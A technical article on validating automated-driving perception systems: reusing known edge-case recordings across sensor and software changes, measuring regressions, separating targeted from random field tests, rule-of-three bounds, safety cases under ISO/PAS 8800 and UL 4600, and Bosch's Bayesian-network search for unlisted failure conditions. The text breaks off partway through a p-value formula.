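The 2021 workshop identified automated vehicles in traffic as the obvious missing source of edge cases. Such vehicles can record the uneventful kilometres that GIDAS lacks, so engineers could estimate exposure and controllability separately. They can also store the raw signals, the object list and the planned actions, from which engineers could tell whether a car failed to brake because a van hid the pedestrian, the software did not detect her or the planner did not respond to her.

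Neurohr and colleagues suggest comparing an automated vehicle's risk with the human risk for the same factor. For occlusion, the vehicle would have to cause fewer than 32.6 serious or fatal accidents per billion kilometres. A fleet with no such accidents would need to drive about 92 million urban kilometres to show this with 95 percent confidence, assuming that accidents are independent and the roads are comparable. For fatal accidents alone, where the human figure is about 0.4 per billion kilometres, it would need to drive about 7.5 billion kilometres.

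Few suppliers could wait that long before releasing a new sensor. They would learn sooner from near misses, such as a pedestrian whom the camera detects late but the car still avoids.

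## Reusing cases when the sensors and software change

When a supplier replaces its camera and software, it still has its recordings of scenes where the old product failed, such as one of a woman in fog whom it did not detect. How well that failure predicts the new product's behaviour depends on what caused it and what the supplier has changed. If the fog was the cause, the new product will probably struggle too, but if the cause was a quirk of the old neural network, the problem may have disappeared with that network. Either way, the old failure is a reason to test the new product, but it doesn't replace the test.

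Running that test can be difficult, because the old recording may not match what the new camera would have seen.

### What survives in an entry

An entry can hold a raw recording, labels for the objects in it, a description of the scene, and a diagnosis of why the old product failed, and some of these stay useful longer than others.

| Change | Raw recording | Labels | Scene description | Diagnosed cause |
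|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher camera resolution | Lacks the new camera's detail | Positions stay valid; small objects may need new labels | Stays valid | "Too few pixels" may no longer apply; "too little contrast" may |
| New mounting position | Shows the wrong viewpoint | Positions on the road stay valid; outlines in the image do not | Stays valid | Blocked views may appear or disappear |
| Added radar | Stays valid for the camera; has no radar data | Positions stay valid | Needs details that matter to radar, such as nearby posts | Stays valid for the camera, perhaps not for the whole product |
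| Retrained network | Stays valid | Stay valid if the class definitions stay the same | Stays valid | Needs checking again |

The recording is the most accurate part of the entry and the first to become outdated. The description stays useful longest, but somebody has to stage or simulate the scene again before running a test.

Suppose the old camera's images are 1,280 pixels wide, the new camera's are 3,840, and both cover 60 degrees. A car travelling at 50 km/h must detect a woman 1.7 metres tall at a range of 42 metres. At that range, she is about 45 pixels tall in the old image and would be about 135 in the new one. Engineers can enlarge the old image threefold, but this adds no detail.

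The old recording may also have lost most of the difference between her coat and the fog. At 42 metres the coat has about 2.4 percent contrast. If the old camera stored 256 equal steps of brightness, the coat would differ from a mid-grey background by about three steps. With 4,096 steps, the difference would be about 49. The new product could therefore fail on the enlarged recording and still detect her in the street. It could also detect her in the recording and miss her in the street, because enlarging an image smooths out noise, while the new camera's smaller pixels might produce it.

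Mounting the camera elsewhere causes a different problem. If the new camera sits 50 centimetres lower, the woman moves up in the image by about 13 pixels at the old resolution, while a parked car 10 metres away moves up by about 55. Shifting the whole image cannot correct both, or show what the parked car would now hide.

A replay of the fog scene also keeps the old camera's exposure settings, so it cannot show how the new camera would adjust to the fog. *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms* (2017) describes common image datasets as biased towards the sensor that recorded them. It studies the effect on detection using photographs of five objects, taken at seven light levels with 64 combinations of shutter speed and electronic amplification.

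According to *Resolution and accuracy of non-linear regression of PSF with artificial neural networks* (2018), changing a single optical property makes the whole catalogue of recorded scenes obsolete. This warning is fair for the recordings but too pessimistic for the rest of each database entry.

### BMW's questions and the workshop's objection

BMW's Benoit Vanholme left two questions open at the 2021 ARCADE workshop. The first, "validity", was whether defects come from specific factors or occur at random. The second, "transferability", was whether safe behaviour in edge cases carries over to easier ones, which would allow fewer tests. "Transferability" did not refer to transfer from an old product to its successor.

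The cause of an old product's failure still matters when engineers test its successor. If fog caused the failure, they know to test the new product in fog. But they have little reason to prefer this scene to any other if the failure was essentially random.

Other participants objected that even new training data changes which scenes are difficult. Kalisvaart and colleagues report that these participants still wanted a repository that the industry keeps updating as new cases turn up on the road.

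Some causes of difficulty persist longer than others, so some cases stay useful longer as sensors and software change. Fog scatters light and parked vans block views whatever network the supplier uses, and pedestrians will keep crossing away from crosswalks. But a tendency to confuse pedestrians with posts may be specific to one trained network.

There is some evidence that physical causes of failure persist when the software changes. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) added simulated camera faults to images and ran several object detectors on them. The faults affected every detector to a relevant extent, and none was significantly more robust than the others. The effect varied by fault, though. Banding had little effect even in the worst case, where one detector's score fell from 88 to 84 percent, and some detectors performed well on unsharp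 images.

*Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study mostly by engineers at Mercedes-Benz, compared cameras placed as on an SUV with cameras placed as on a subcompact car, 50 centimetres lower and closer together. The researchers recorded the same simulated drives with both setups and trained six detectors separately on each set of images. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, a scale from 0 to 100 on which missed objects and false detections both lower the score. All six scored lower with the subcompact's cameras, even when trained on images from them, by an average of 3.4 points. The researchers attribute the difference to other objects blocking more of the view, which retraining cannot change.

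But on the subcompact's images, the six SUV-trained detectors scored 7.8 to 35.4 points lower than detectors trained for those cameras. The camera change was the same for all six, so the variation in loss came from the networks' designs. *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a similar weakness with a larger change of viewpoint, from vehicles to fixed roadside cameras.

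Other work also links failures to particular networks. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) identifies five mechanisms that make detectors miss objects, all in detectors that start from a preset grid of candidate boxes. A successor without such a grid might not share them. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how a new network design trained on the same data can make fewer mistakes overall but different ones. Its resistance to deliberately manipulated images can also get worse.

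*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) also supports the workshop's claim about training data. It reports that retraining on an enlarged dataset can produce a model that is better overall but gets many examples wrong that the old model got right.

### Regressions behind a better average

Those newly wrong answers are regressions, and an average score can hide them. In this invented example, a supplier tests two versions of its software on 980 ordinary scenes and 20 known cases:

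| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes passed | 882 of 980 | 921 of 980 |
| Known cases passed | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| All scenes passed | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The new version looks better overall, but it passes four fewer known cases. If it fixed one old failure, it must fail five cases that the old version passed, so the net drop understates the number of new failures.

Researchers call each of those five a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures them with the negative flip rate:

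negative flip rate = tests that the old version passed and the new one fails / all tests

For the known cases, that is 5/20, or 25 percent. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a study of language models, instead divides by the number of tests the old version passed, which would give 5/18, or 28 percent. Engineers should check which definition a source uses before comparing published rates.

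A recent measurement comes from Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their old network learned half the categories, and a larger new network learned all of them. Their published error and flip rates imply this breakdown for photographs in the original categories:

| | New network right | New network wrong |
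|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 68.3% | 6.1% |
| Old network wrong | 9.4% | 16.2% |

Accuracy rose from 74.5 to 77.7 percent, but the new network misclassified about one in twelve of the photographs that the old one had got right.

The table also shows that old failures predicted new ones, though far from perfectly. The new network misclassified 63 percent of the photographs that the old network had misclassified, but only 8 percent of the others.

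This finding is encouraging for keeping known cases, but the evidence comes from photographs, not driving scenes. The two networks belong to the same family and share training images, and some photographs may be too ambiguous for any network to classify reliably. The link could be weaker between products with different cameras or very different software. On the other hand, doubling the number of categories is a drastic update, and Ricci and colleagues consider negative flips most likely when categories are added.

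Their own method trains the new network to preserve the old one's correct answers. One version cut the negative flip rate from 6.1 to 3.5 percent and also improved accuracy. A supplier could use such a method but would still have to look for remaining regressions.

Replaying recordings takes few enough resources that a supplier may as well run them all, including the cases that the old product passed. Rerunning only the cases most likely to regress would save time, but the language-model study found no signal that predicts regressions across all the updates it examined.

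*One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) describes another change that an average hid, in learned world models, which predict how a scene will develop. Fixing a fault moved accuracy only from 48.3 to 48.5 percent, so a check based on accuracy would have passed both the faulty and the fixed version. The paper proposes running each test in several fixed configurations and comparing the pattern of results. The fog scene, for example, could be run at five densities of fog. If the old version passes all five and the new one passes three, the engineers learn that the new version is weaker, even if it still passes at the original density.

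A new perception network can also disrupt an unchanged planner, because in some designs the planner uses the network's internal signals instead of an object list. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) compares three remedies after an update: retraining the planner from scratch, adjusting it, and adding a small layer that translates the new signals for it. In such designs, a correct object list in the fog scene would not show that the planner still responds correctly.

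### Re-creating the scene for a new camera

If only the lens changes, engineers can estimate how the old lens blurred each point of light, remove that blur and apply the new lens's blur. The 2018 paper on optics demonstrates this by degrading a picture from a high-quality consumer camera until it looks like one taken through a mass-produced car lens. A supplier is more likely to be replacing a poor camera with a better one, which is harder because filtering cannot restore detail that the old camera never recorded.

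Reusing a recording for a camera in a new mounting position requires a three-dimensional model of the scene. Neural rendering builds this model from the recorded images and uses it to produce images from other viewpoints. Embacher and colleagues first render the original viewpoint and compare it with the recording. If the rendering is good enough, they render the view from the new camera position.

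They used this process to convert SUV images into training data for the subcompact. On average, it reduced the loss caused by the camera change from 18.5 points to 7.8. The detector that had lost the most gained 27.5 points, while another gained only 0.1.

These results concern training data. To reuse an old test, a supplier would need to train a detector on real images from the new camera and then test it on converted images from the old one. Embacher and colleagues did not try that combination.

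Their image-quality scores also suggest that the woman in the fog would be hard to render accurately. In images rendered from the new viewpoint, pixels were typically wrong by about 5 percent of the full brightness range. At 42 metres, her coat differs from a mid-grey background by only about 1 percent of that range. The errors would probably be smaller in a nearly featureless foggy image, but the rendering could still erase her or leave a smudge that makes her easier to detect. Embacher and colleagues leave adverse weather to future work.

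In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024), Lindström, Hess and colleagues from the Swedish driving-software company Zenseact and Chalmers University of Technology tested how well detectors trained on real images work on rendered ones. They rendered viewpoints for which they also had real images. One detector's average precision fell by more than half on the rendered images, while another's fell much less.

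The group also checked whether each detector found the same objects in the real and rendered images. It scored the detections from the real images by treating those from the rendered images as correct, then did the reverse and averaged the two scores. This "detection agreement" is more useful than accuracy for checking a converted test, because a detector can be equally accurate on both versions and still miss different people. Agreement fell with distance, which is a concern for a test that depends on detecting someone 42 metres away.

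Lindström and colleagues left out scenes at night or in heavy rain because no rendering method for driving scenes could handle lens flare and spray at the time. Their renderer also treated pedestrians as rigid, without moving arms or legs. The scenes a supplier most wants to preserve may therefore convert least well.

Training the detectors on some rendered images narrowed the gap considerably. However, a supplier that adapts its network only for the test is no longer testing the product it sells, and if it sells the adapted network, it has to check that the change did not worsen performance on real images.

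*NeuroNCAP* (2024) reports more favourable results from comparing real and rendered versions of 14 driving sequences. One driving model detected objects almost equally well in both, and another lost about 3 points on the rendered versions. The sample is small, and the comparison used the original drives, not a new camera layout.

*GS-Net* (2024) addresses a problem closer to the supplier's. It rendered views for a different sensor layout, then ran the same depth-estimating software on the renderings and on real images from that layout. It rated renderings as more reusable the more closely the two outputs matched. *MV2* (2026) provides real images for such comparisons, taken by cameras on a car, a scooter and a drone.

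Newer methods use generative models to repair the holes and distortions that appear when the viewpoint moves by a metre or more. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also fills in areas the original camera never saw. This helps simulate a lane change but is risky for a test, since plausible scenery could cover the place where a pedestrian stood. Che and colleagues found that repairs based only on the rendered image could be blurry or contain invented content, and they reduced these errors by adding a nearby real image and lidar measurements. Lidar would help less in the fog scene, where less than 1 percent of the signal would return from 42 metres.

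A supplier could check its conversion by first rendering the old viewpoint and running the old software on it. If that software now detects the woman, the rendering has made the scene easier. Engineers could then mount both cameras on one car, record a dummy crossing in natural fog, and convert the old camera's images. The new software should give nearly the same results on the converted images as on the new camera's real ones. Engineers need to compare the software's outputs because images that look realistic to people can still differ in ways that matter to a network, as *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* warns.

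This work is hardly worth doing for a single scene, because the new recordings could replace the old one. It is worthwhile if one round of checking lets the supplier convert hundreds of similar scenes.

### Keeping test cases out of the training data

A failed case is an obvious choice of training data for the next network, but a recording used for training is no longer an independent test. The network may have learned to recognise the particular street, coat and lamp posts in the recording, and could still miss a different pedestrian in another street. A pass would show only that the network can handle a scene it was trained on.

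*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, a Bosch paper, gives rules for keeping test data separate from training data. Engineers may not split consecutive frames from one video between the two, because the frames are almost identical. They could also record test data on different days and in different places from the training data. By the same logic, an enlarged, re-rendered or artificially foggier copy of a recording must stay in the same set as the original.

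To keep an independent test of the fog scene, a supplier could record ten crossings in different streets, with different dummies and coats, then train on six and withhold four. If the next product generation reuses the training data or starts from the trained network, those six cannot serve as independent tests for it either. The entry should therefore list every product trained on each recording.

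The four withheld recordings also become less independent over time, because developers gradually tune the software to any test they reuse. The Bosch paper recommends keeping the final evaluation data unseen until the end. In practice, a supplier needs to keep adding new variants.

A variant is useful only if it preserves the cause of the original failure. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried to ensure this for simulated driving in *Bug2Scenario*. Their method uses a language model to help identify the cause of a failure and suggest changes to the road users, route or weather. Fixed rules turn these suggestions into scenes that a simulator can run, and people check the results to see whether the same thing went wrong.

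In one example, a car hit another road user in its path. The language model produced a scene in which the car ran a red light when given only the word "collision", but it produced the same kind of collision as the original when given a description of the cause. Across all the tests, the method increased the share of variants that clearly preserved the cause by 6.7 percentage points over a language model alone, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). With borderline cases included, the gain was 10.6 points and significant (p = 0.011). These results modestly support the method, but people still have to do much of the checking.

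A supplier that tries this on the fog scene will have to keep the old software working, because if the new product passes a variant, its result can't show whether the cause of the original failure is still there. The old product should still miss the woman in the variant for the same reason.

### Adding, merging and retiring entries

The maintenance practices below are inferences from the evidence on reuse, not any supplier's published rules.

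When engineers add an entry, they should store its four parts separately and record whether they think the cause lies in the physics, the traffic or one network, so that later engineers know which entries to recheck after a change. The database will keep needing new entries because the world changes as well as the product. One example, from the Bosch paper, is new vehicles that look different from anything in the training data.

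Merging entries is risky if engineers compare only their symptoms. Two entries may both show a missed pedestrian in fog, but in one she had too little contrast and in the other a van hid her until the last moment. Better software might fix the first problem but not the second. If the causes match, it makes sense to merge the descriptions and keep both recordings as variants.

A supplier that changes cameras can't re-record everything at once. It should probably start with severe cases that are hard to render well, such as those in fog, heavy rain or darkness. Clear daytime scenes are better candidates for re-rendering. If the supplier has only retrained the network, it can replay the existing recordings unchanged.

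Passing a test is a poor reason to retire an entry from the database, because a later version of the software may fail it again. Adding a radar to the car is also a poor reason. Participants at the ARCADE workshop pointed out that a scene that is difficult for only one sensor still matters, because the others may fail and leave the car relying on that one.

Better reasons to retire a case are that its labels are wrong and nobody can correct them, that another recording tests the same thing better, or that the product no longer operates in those conditions. Even then, the supplier can stop running the test but keep the description and diagnosis. These take up almost no space and may be needed if a later product has to drive in fog, for example.

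## Bosch's two kinds of testing and what each can prove

When a new product passes every case in the database, its supplier knows that it handles those recordings, but not how often it will fail on the road. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), Oliver Willers and three colleagues at Bosch treated handling known cases and estimating the failure rate as separate problems. They listed nine safety concerns about neural networks in perception systems and ten ways to reduce them. One is testing, which they divided into two kinds.

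Targeted tests cover critical cases that engineers already know or can predict. The material can come from a database of known cases, the CV-HAZOP catalogue, images with added noise or blur, or software that searches for combinations of conditions in which the network fails. Field tests use driving data that the supplier collects at random, because Willers and colleagues think engineers can find unpredictable problems only by chance.

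Random collection still needs a plan. The supplier lists the factors that matter where the product will operate, such as weather, road types and small differences in sensor mounting, and checks how often each occurs in the recordings. It then examines the raw data for gaps that could not be found from any written list, such as an unusual distribution of pixel values.

Once a test driver had reported that the network missed the pedestrian in fog, that case could be used for a targeted test. If the same network also missed people pushing wheelbarrows, nobody would think to test for that until a car encountered such a person.

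### Why the two need separate data

Collecting rare scenes through random driving takes too long. Suppose a pedestrian crosses in thick fog in 1 of every 100,000 encounters, where an encounter means one pedestrian coming near the car's path. A supplier would have to record about 15 million encounters to get 150 such crossings from random driving, but it could stage 150 on foggy mornings in a season or two.

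The obvious shortcut is to add staged or saved scenes to the random test set, but this spoils the set as an estimate of average performance. A test score predicts performance on the road only if the test data are a random sample of what the product will meet there. Imagine a set of 10,000 random clips on which the software fails 100 times, or 1 percent. The supplier adds 500 known cases, and the software fails on 100 of those as well:

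| | Random clips only | With 500 known cases added |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 of 10,000 (1.0%) | 200 of 10,500 (1.9%) |
| New version, which fixes only the known cases | 100 of 10,000 (1.0%) | 100 of 10,500 (0.95%) |

The failure rate seems to have halved on the mixed set but has barely changed on the road, because the known cases make up almost 5 percent of the mixed set and a tiny fraction of real driving. The supplier could correct for this by weighting each added clip by how often its scene occurs in real driving, but it would need to know that frequency, so reporting the two results separately is simpler.

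Willers and colleagues also argue that people can hardly predict which rare situations will be critical for a network, because it responds to pixel values and not to what a scene means. Experts may therefore fill the separate set of difficult scenes with ones that look alarming but that the network handles easily. Cases from real failures are better in this respect because at least one network got them wrong, though its successor may not.

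No supplier can do enough random driving to cover everything that happens on public roads, so the Bosch engineers conclude that suppliers must combine field tests with other methods before releasing a product.

### What Bosch changed in 2023

Two of the four returned to the subject with new co-authors. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) expanded the nine concerns to fourteen and sorted them into four groups: the open world, the data, the network, and its evaluation. The concern about rare critical situations stayed essentially the same. The concern that development data may represent the real world poorly was split into four. The paper also added two concerns, one about side effects of the choices developers make in training and one about gaps between what they intend, what they specify and what the trained network does.

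The newer paper leaves out countermeasures because they depend on the particular system, whereas a list of concerns can carry over between projects. It therefore neither repeats nor withdraws the pairing of targeted and random tests.

It does make a clearer case for curated test sets. Abrecht and colleagues accept that a test set need not be a random sample when its purpose is to measure the effect of one factor. But they point out that a rare case isn't necessarily hard, even if nothing like it appeared in the training data.

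According to Bosch, images from a different camera can make an estimate of road performance wrong without anybody noticing, but they can still be useful for testing robustness. So a supplier with a new camera might reasonably keep its old fog recordings as targeted tests while excluding old random drives from its estimate of the failure rate. The list of concerns depends on the sensors and the way the system combines them staying much the same, so a supplier that adds a radar should go through the list again.

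### Dividing up the failure rate

Neither Bosch paper puts the division of labour into a formula, but one follows from basic probability. Sort all encounters into conditions that do not overlap, such as "crossing in thick fog by day" and "crossing in clear air at night". Then:

total failure rate = Σ P(condition) × P(failure | condition) + remainder

P(condition) is the exposure, the share of encounters in that condition. P(failure | condition) is the share of those encounters in which the product fails. The remainder covers failures in unlisted conditions. If two conditions overlap, the sum counts some failures twice, so "fog" and "night" need a third entry for fog at night.

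Curated tests give information about P(failure | condition). They can't be used to estimate exposure, or how often each condition occurs on the road, because the supplier decided how many fog clips to include. They also can't be used to estimate the remainder, which falls outside the listed conditions, because every clip in the database belongs to a listed condition by definition. Both estimates require random driving data.

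The fog crossing occurs in 1 in 100,000 encounters. The old product misses the pedestrian in 20 percent of such crossings and the new one in 2 percent. The crossing's contribution to the total therefore falls from 2 per million encounters (0.20/100,000) to 0.2 per million (0.02/100,000), an improvement of 1.8 per million.

Whether that improvement is large depends on the comparison. It would mean 18 fewer missed pedestrians a day if a million cars each met ten pedestrians daily. But if the old product's total failure rate was 50 per million, the improvement cuts it by 3.6 percent, and even a perfect fix for fog would have left 48 failures per million.

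Curated tests can detect this improvement easily. With 100 independent fog crossings, the old product would fail about 20 and the new one about 2. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the failure rates, roughly 13 to 29 percent and 0.2 to 7 percent, do not overlap.

Random driving would almost certainly not reveal the difference between the two products. In 10 million encounters, the old product would fail about 500 times and the new one about 482, but chance alone typically shifts such counts by about 22 in either direction. The supplier would need about 120 million encounters for each product to tell them apart with reasonable confidence.

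Ten million random encounters would include about 100 fog crossings, enough to estimate their frequency (the exposure figure) to within about 20 percent. If the supplier instead relied on an expert's guess that was ten times too high, it would overestimate the benefit of its new product tenfold, and no number of fog tests would reveal the mistake.

The 100 test crossings must also resemble fog crossings on the road. If engineers choose only the densest fog and the darkest coats, the 2 percent is the failure rate for those crossings, and the rate for all fog crossings is probably lower. A file of past failures has the same bias, because it leaves out scenes that the old product handled. To estimate the rate for fog, a supplier has to sample fog crossings at random.

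All this counts every failure equally. For risk, each term also needs a factor for severity, as in the calculation from German accident records.

### The rule of three

If a product has not failed in n random, independent trials, its true failure rate is probably small, but it need not be zero. The rule of three puts a limit on it. If the failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5 percent:

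(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 300 trials and no failures, the bound is 1 percent. One failure would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

The calculation resembles the one behind the 59 fog runs needed to support a 95 percent detection rate. It is not valid for the whole database, mainly because experts chose the clips, so passing 300 clips does not show that the product fails in fewer than 1 percent of encounters on the road.

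Suppose the 300 clips cover fog, glare and darkness, which together make up 2 percent of encounters, and the new product handles every clip. But because of a quirk in its training, it misses 1.5 percent of pedestrians in ordinary daylight. Its failure rate on the road is then almost 1.5 percent despite the perfect score. Conversely, a product that fails 60 of the 300 clips could still have a very low failure rate on the road if the scenes it fails are rare enough.

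The clips are also unlikely to be independent. If they are 30 variations on each of 10 original scenes, and the product tends to pass or fail all variations of a scene together, the supplier has closer to 10 trials than 300. Ten trials without a failure give an upper bound of 26 percent on the failure rate. If developers have tuned the software to these clips, a pass is even weaker evidence.

If an earlier product failed 60 of the 300 clips and the new one passes them all, the new one has fixed those failures and introduced no new ones among the other 240. This is useful to know before a release. A random sample of 300 encounters would have only a 0.3 percent chance of including even one fog crossing.

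To estimate the failure rate on the road, though, the supplier needs random trials. Hoss and colleagues cite a proposed target of 10 million hours between perception failures that could make a car behave unsafely. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 30 million hours without such a failure to support this target with 95 percent confidence. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would take more than eight years. Changing the software would restart the count, unless the supplier had kept the raw recordings and could replay them.

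Even then, a missed pedestrian whom nobody labels and the car does not hit would count as a success.

### A safety case for a stopped car

A safety case combines the two kinds of evidence. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. The argument divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each is small enough to support with a test or an analysis.

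In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada and the Japanese supplier DENSO published a template for the perception part of such an argument. Their top claim is a limit on how often perception software errors cause a crash. They split this limit by hazard, then by conditions that affect perception, and suggest CV-HAZOP as a source of those conditions. The result is an exposure-weighted sum like the one above, with a separate term for hazards that the analysis missed.

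In Bosch's worked example, a car with a lidar detector approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 km/h. A tracker keeps tracking the vehicle for a while if the detector loses it, so one missed frame does no harm. The researchers calculated from physics and simulation that the detector would have to miss the vehicle in at least 14 frames of an approach lasting up to 55 frames before a crash became possible. They then measured how often it missed the vehicle ahead in a public dataset from Karlsruhe, treating crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, as a separate condition.

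| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the vehicle | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on that rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Upper bound on approaches with 14 or more misses | 11.5 per million | 2,060 per million |
| Contribution to the total bound | 11 per million | 89 per million |

The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but they account for almost nine tenths of the total bound because there were only 67 crowded frames. With so few frames, the true miss rate could be much higher than the measured one.

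This is a good argument for targeted testing. If Salay and colleagues had tested 1,479 crowded frames and measured the same 4.5 percent, the total bound would have fallen from about 100 per million approaches to about 11. Collecting that many crowded frames by chance would have taken about 22 times as much driving, so deliberately recording busy streets would be far quicker. But their method assumes a representative sample, so the extra recordings would have to be of ordinary crowded scenes, not just ones where an earlier detector had failed.

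As it stands, the bound is too loose for a product. It allows a crash in 1 of 10,000 approaches, or one every 5,000 kilometres at the example's assumed rate of one approach every 500 metres. It is only an upper limit for a research detector, though, and it assumes that every approach with 14 missed frames ends in a crash.

In another respect, the bound may be too low, because the calculation treats misses in the detector's ten frames per second as independent events. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for unusual vehicles, since a detector that misses one in the first frame will probably miss it in all the others. If one stationary vehicle in 1,000 were unusual enough for that to happen, such vehicles alone would cause 1,000 dangerous approaches per million, ten times the bound. A single test using a known-case database entry for an oddly shaped trailer could expose this problem.

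The example also shows that a supplier can keep the structure of its argument when it changes its software, because that structure depends on the task and not on the detector. A new detector mainly requires new miss rates, which the supplier can measure on the same test data if the sensor hasn't changed.

### Which claims the database supports

A safety case for the fog crossing would need several claims, and the database is suitable evidence for only some of them.

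| Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| The new product handles the recorded fog crossings that defeated the old one | Known-case database |
| It misses at most a stated share of pedestrians who cross in thick fog | Targeted tests on a representative sample of fog crossings |
| Such crossings make up at most 1 in 100,000 encounters | Random driving data, supported by weather records |
| Conditions that nobody listed add at most a stated number of failures | Random driving data and monitoring of cars in use |
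| The car stops in time once the pedestrian is in the object list | Tests of the whole vehicle |

The database fully supports only the first claim. It can help support the second if the supplier adds fog crossings that the old product handled. The vehicle manufacturer is usually responsible for the last claim.

Evidence for the unlisted conditions is the hardest to obtain. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US government list of situations that lead to crashes, which accounts for 99.4 percent of reported crashes involving light vehicles. A developer that covered every situation on the list might then use the other 0.6 percent as a basis for its evidence about unlisted conditions. Salay and colleagues say this assumes that data on human crashes apply to automated cars. That assumption is generous for a perception system, because the list can include "pedestrian crosses ahead" but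 not the particular coat, posture or background that causes a network to fail.

### What the standards ask for

Passing a list of known cases is not enough to satisfy ISO 21448, because the standard covers the risk from unknown scenarios too. According to Abrecht and colleagues, it also requires developers to monitor vehicles in use, to check their risk estimates and find new risks as the world changes.

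A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024), deals specifically with machine learning. It covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, so it applies to driver assistance as well as automated driving. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue convincingly that there is no unreasonable risk.

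ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on safety arguments, which covers categories of evidence and the role of numerical targets alongside qualitative reasoning. Another clause follows a dataset from its safety analysis and requirements through to verification, validation and maintenance. A supplier following it would manage a collection of test scenes throughout a product's life and have reasons for what it contains. A later clause covers field data, retraining, and renewed validation and approval, when a supplier would rerun its known cases. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish sooner than a full international standard, and ISO has listed it as due for revision since 10 February 2026.

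UL 4600 centers on the safety case. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required a safety case based on explicit claims. The current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it doesn't cover an emergency braking system in an ordinary car.

According to Hoss and colleagues, the draft that preceded the first edition asked manufacturers to give at least two figures to support the claim that perception works acceptably: the rate of missed objects and the rate of ghosts. It did not prescribe how to run the tests. A supplier can calculate both rates from its database, but should label them as rates on known cases. For example, missing 4 pedestrians in 20 known cases is a miss rate of 20 percent on scenes the supplier picked for their difficulty. A reader who took this for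 the miss rate on the road would be badly misled.

Somebody still has to decide what miss rate in fog is low enough. Willers and colleagues found that engineers often cannot derive such thresholds analytically, and hoped that work on standards would help settle them. ISO/PAS 8800 devotes a section to designing thresholds. A threshold for the fog crossing would have to account for how often the scene occurs, how badly a person could be hurt, and whether another sensor would detect her if the camera did not.

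## Finding missing cases in driving data at Bosch and Porsche Engineering

Random driving data includes conditions that experts left off their lists, but somebody has to find them among hundreds of hours of uneventful recordings. Engineers at Bosch and at Porsche Engineering, which develops vehicle technology for Porsche and outside customers, have published two very different methods. The Bosch engineers start from what experts already know and look for failures that this knowledge doesn't explain. Those at Porsche Engineering look for recordings that resemble few others, whether or not anything went wrong in them.

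By coincidence, both accounts feature cars riding on another vehicle, a scene that experts could easily list and just as easily forget.

### Bosch's model of what experts know

The Bosch method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditions joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each condition that depends on others. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023) describes how to build one. Two lidar experts first described what they thought made the software miss objects. Occlusion and truncation (when part of an object lies outside the sensor's view) might cause misses directly. Weather might change the road surface and the light, which affect reflections, and these might also cause misses. Together with the miss itself, these conditions make seven variables.

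The experts draw the arrows, and the data supply the probabilities by simple counting:

P(miss | conditions) = objects missed in those conditions / all objects in those conditions

The team collected the data by driving a car with four lidars on its roof, mostly on motorways. A neural network turned the signals into a list of objects. An object counted as missed if it was in the labelled reference data but nothing in the network's list matched its position.

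When the researchers used one condition at a time to predict misses, they were right 72 to 76 percent of the time. This accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have been right by always guessing the more common outcome.

In a second paper, *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), Adee, Gansch and colleagues used the network to look for what the experts had left out. They learned the probabilities from a random 80 percent of the data. For each object in the other 20 percent, they calculated how surprising the result was, given the conditions in the network.

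### One probability table

Take an invented training set of 10,000 objects and a network with only one condition, occlusion:

| Object | Result | Number | Probability in that condition | Range of p-values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | Missed | 160 of 8,000 | 2% | 0–1.6% | 1 |
| Largely hidden | Missed | 800 of 2,000 | 40% | 1.6–9.6% | 0.42 |
| Largely hidden | Detected | 1,200 of 2,000 | 60% | 9.6–21.6% | 0 |
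| Fully visible | Detected | 7,840 of 8,000 | 98% | 21.6–100% | 0 |

The p-value of a result is the share of training objects whose results were at least as improbable. Many objects tie, so each result gets a range instead of a single value:

p_min = L / (N + 1)

p_max = (L + E + 1) / (N + 1)

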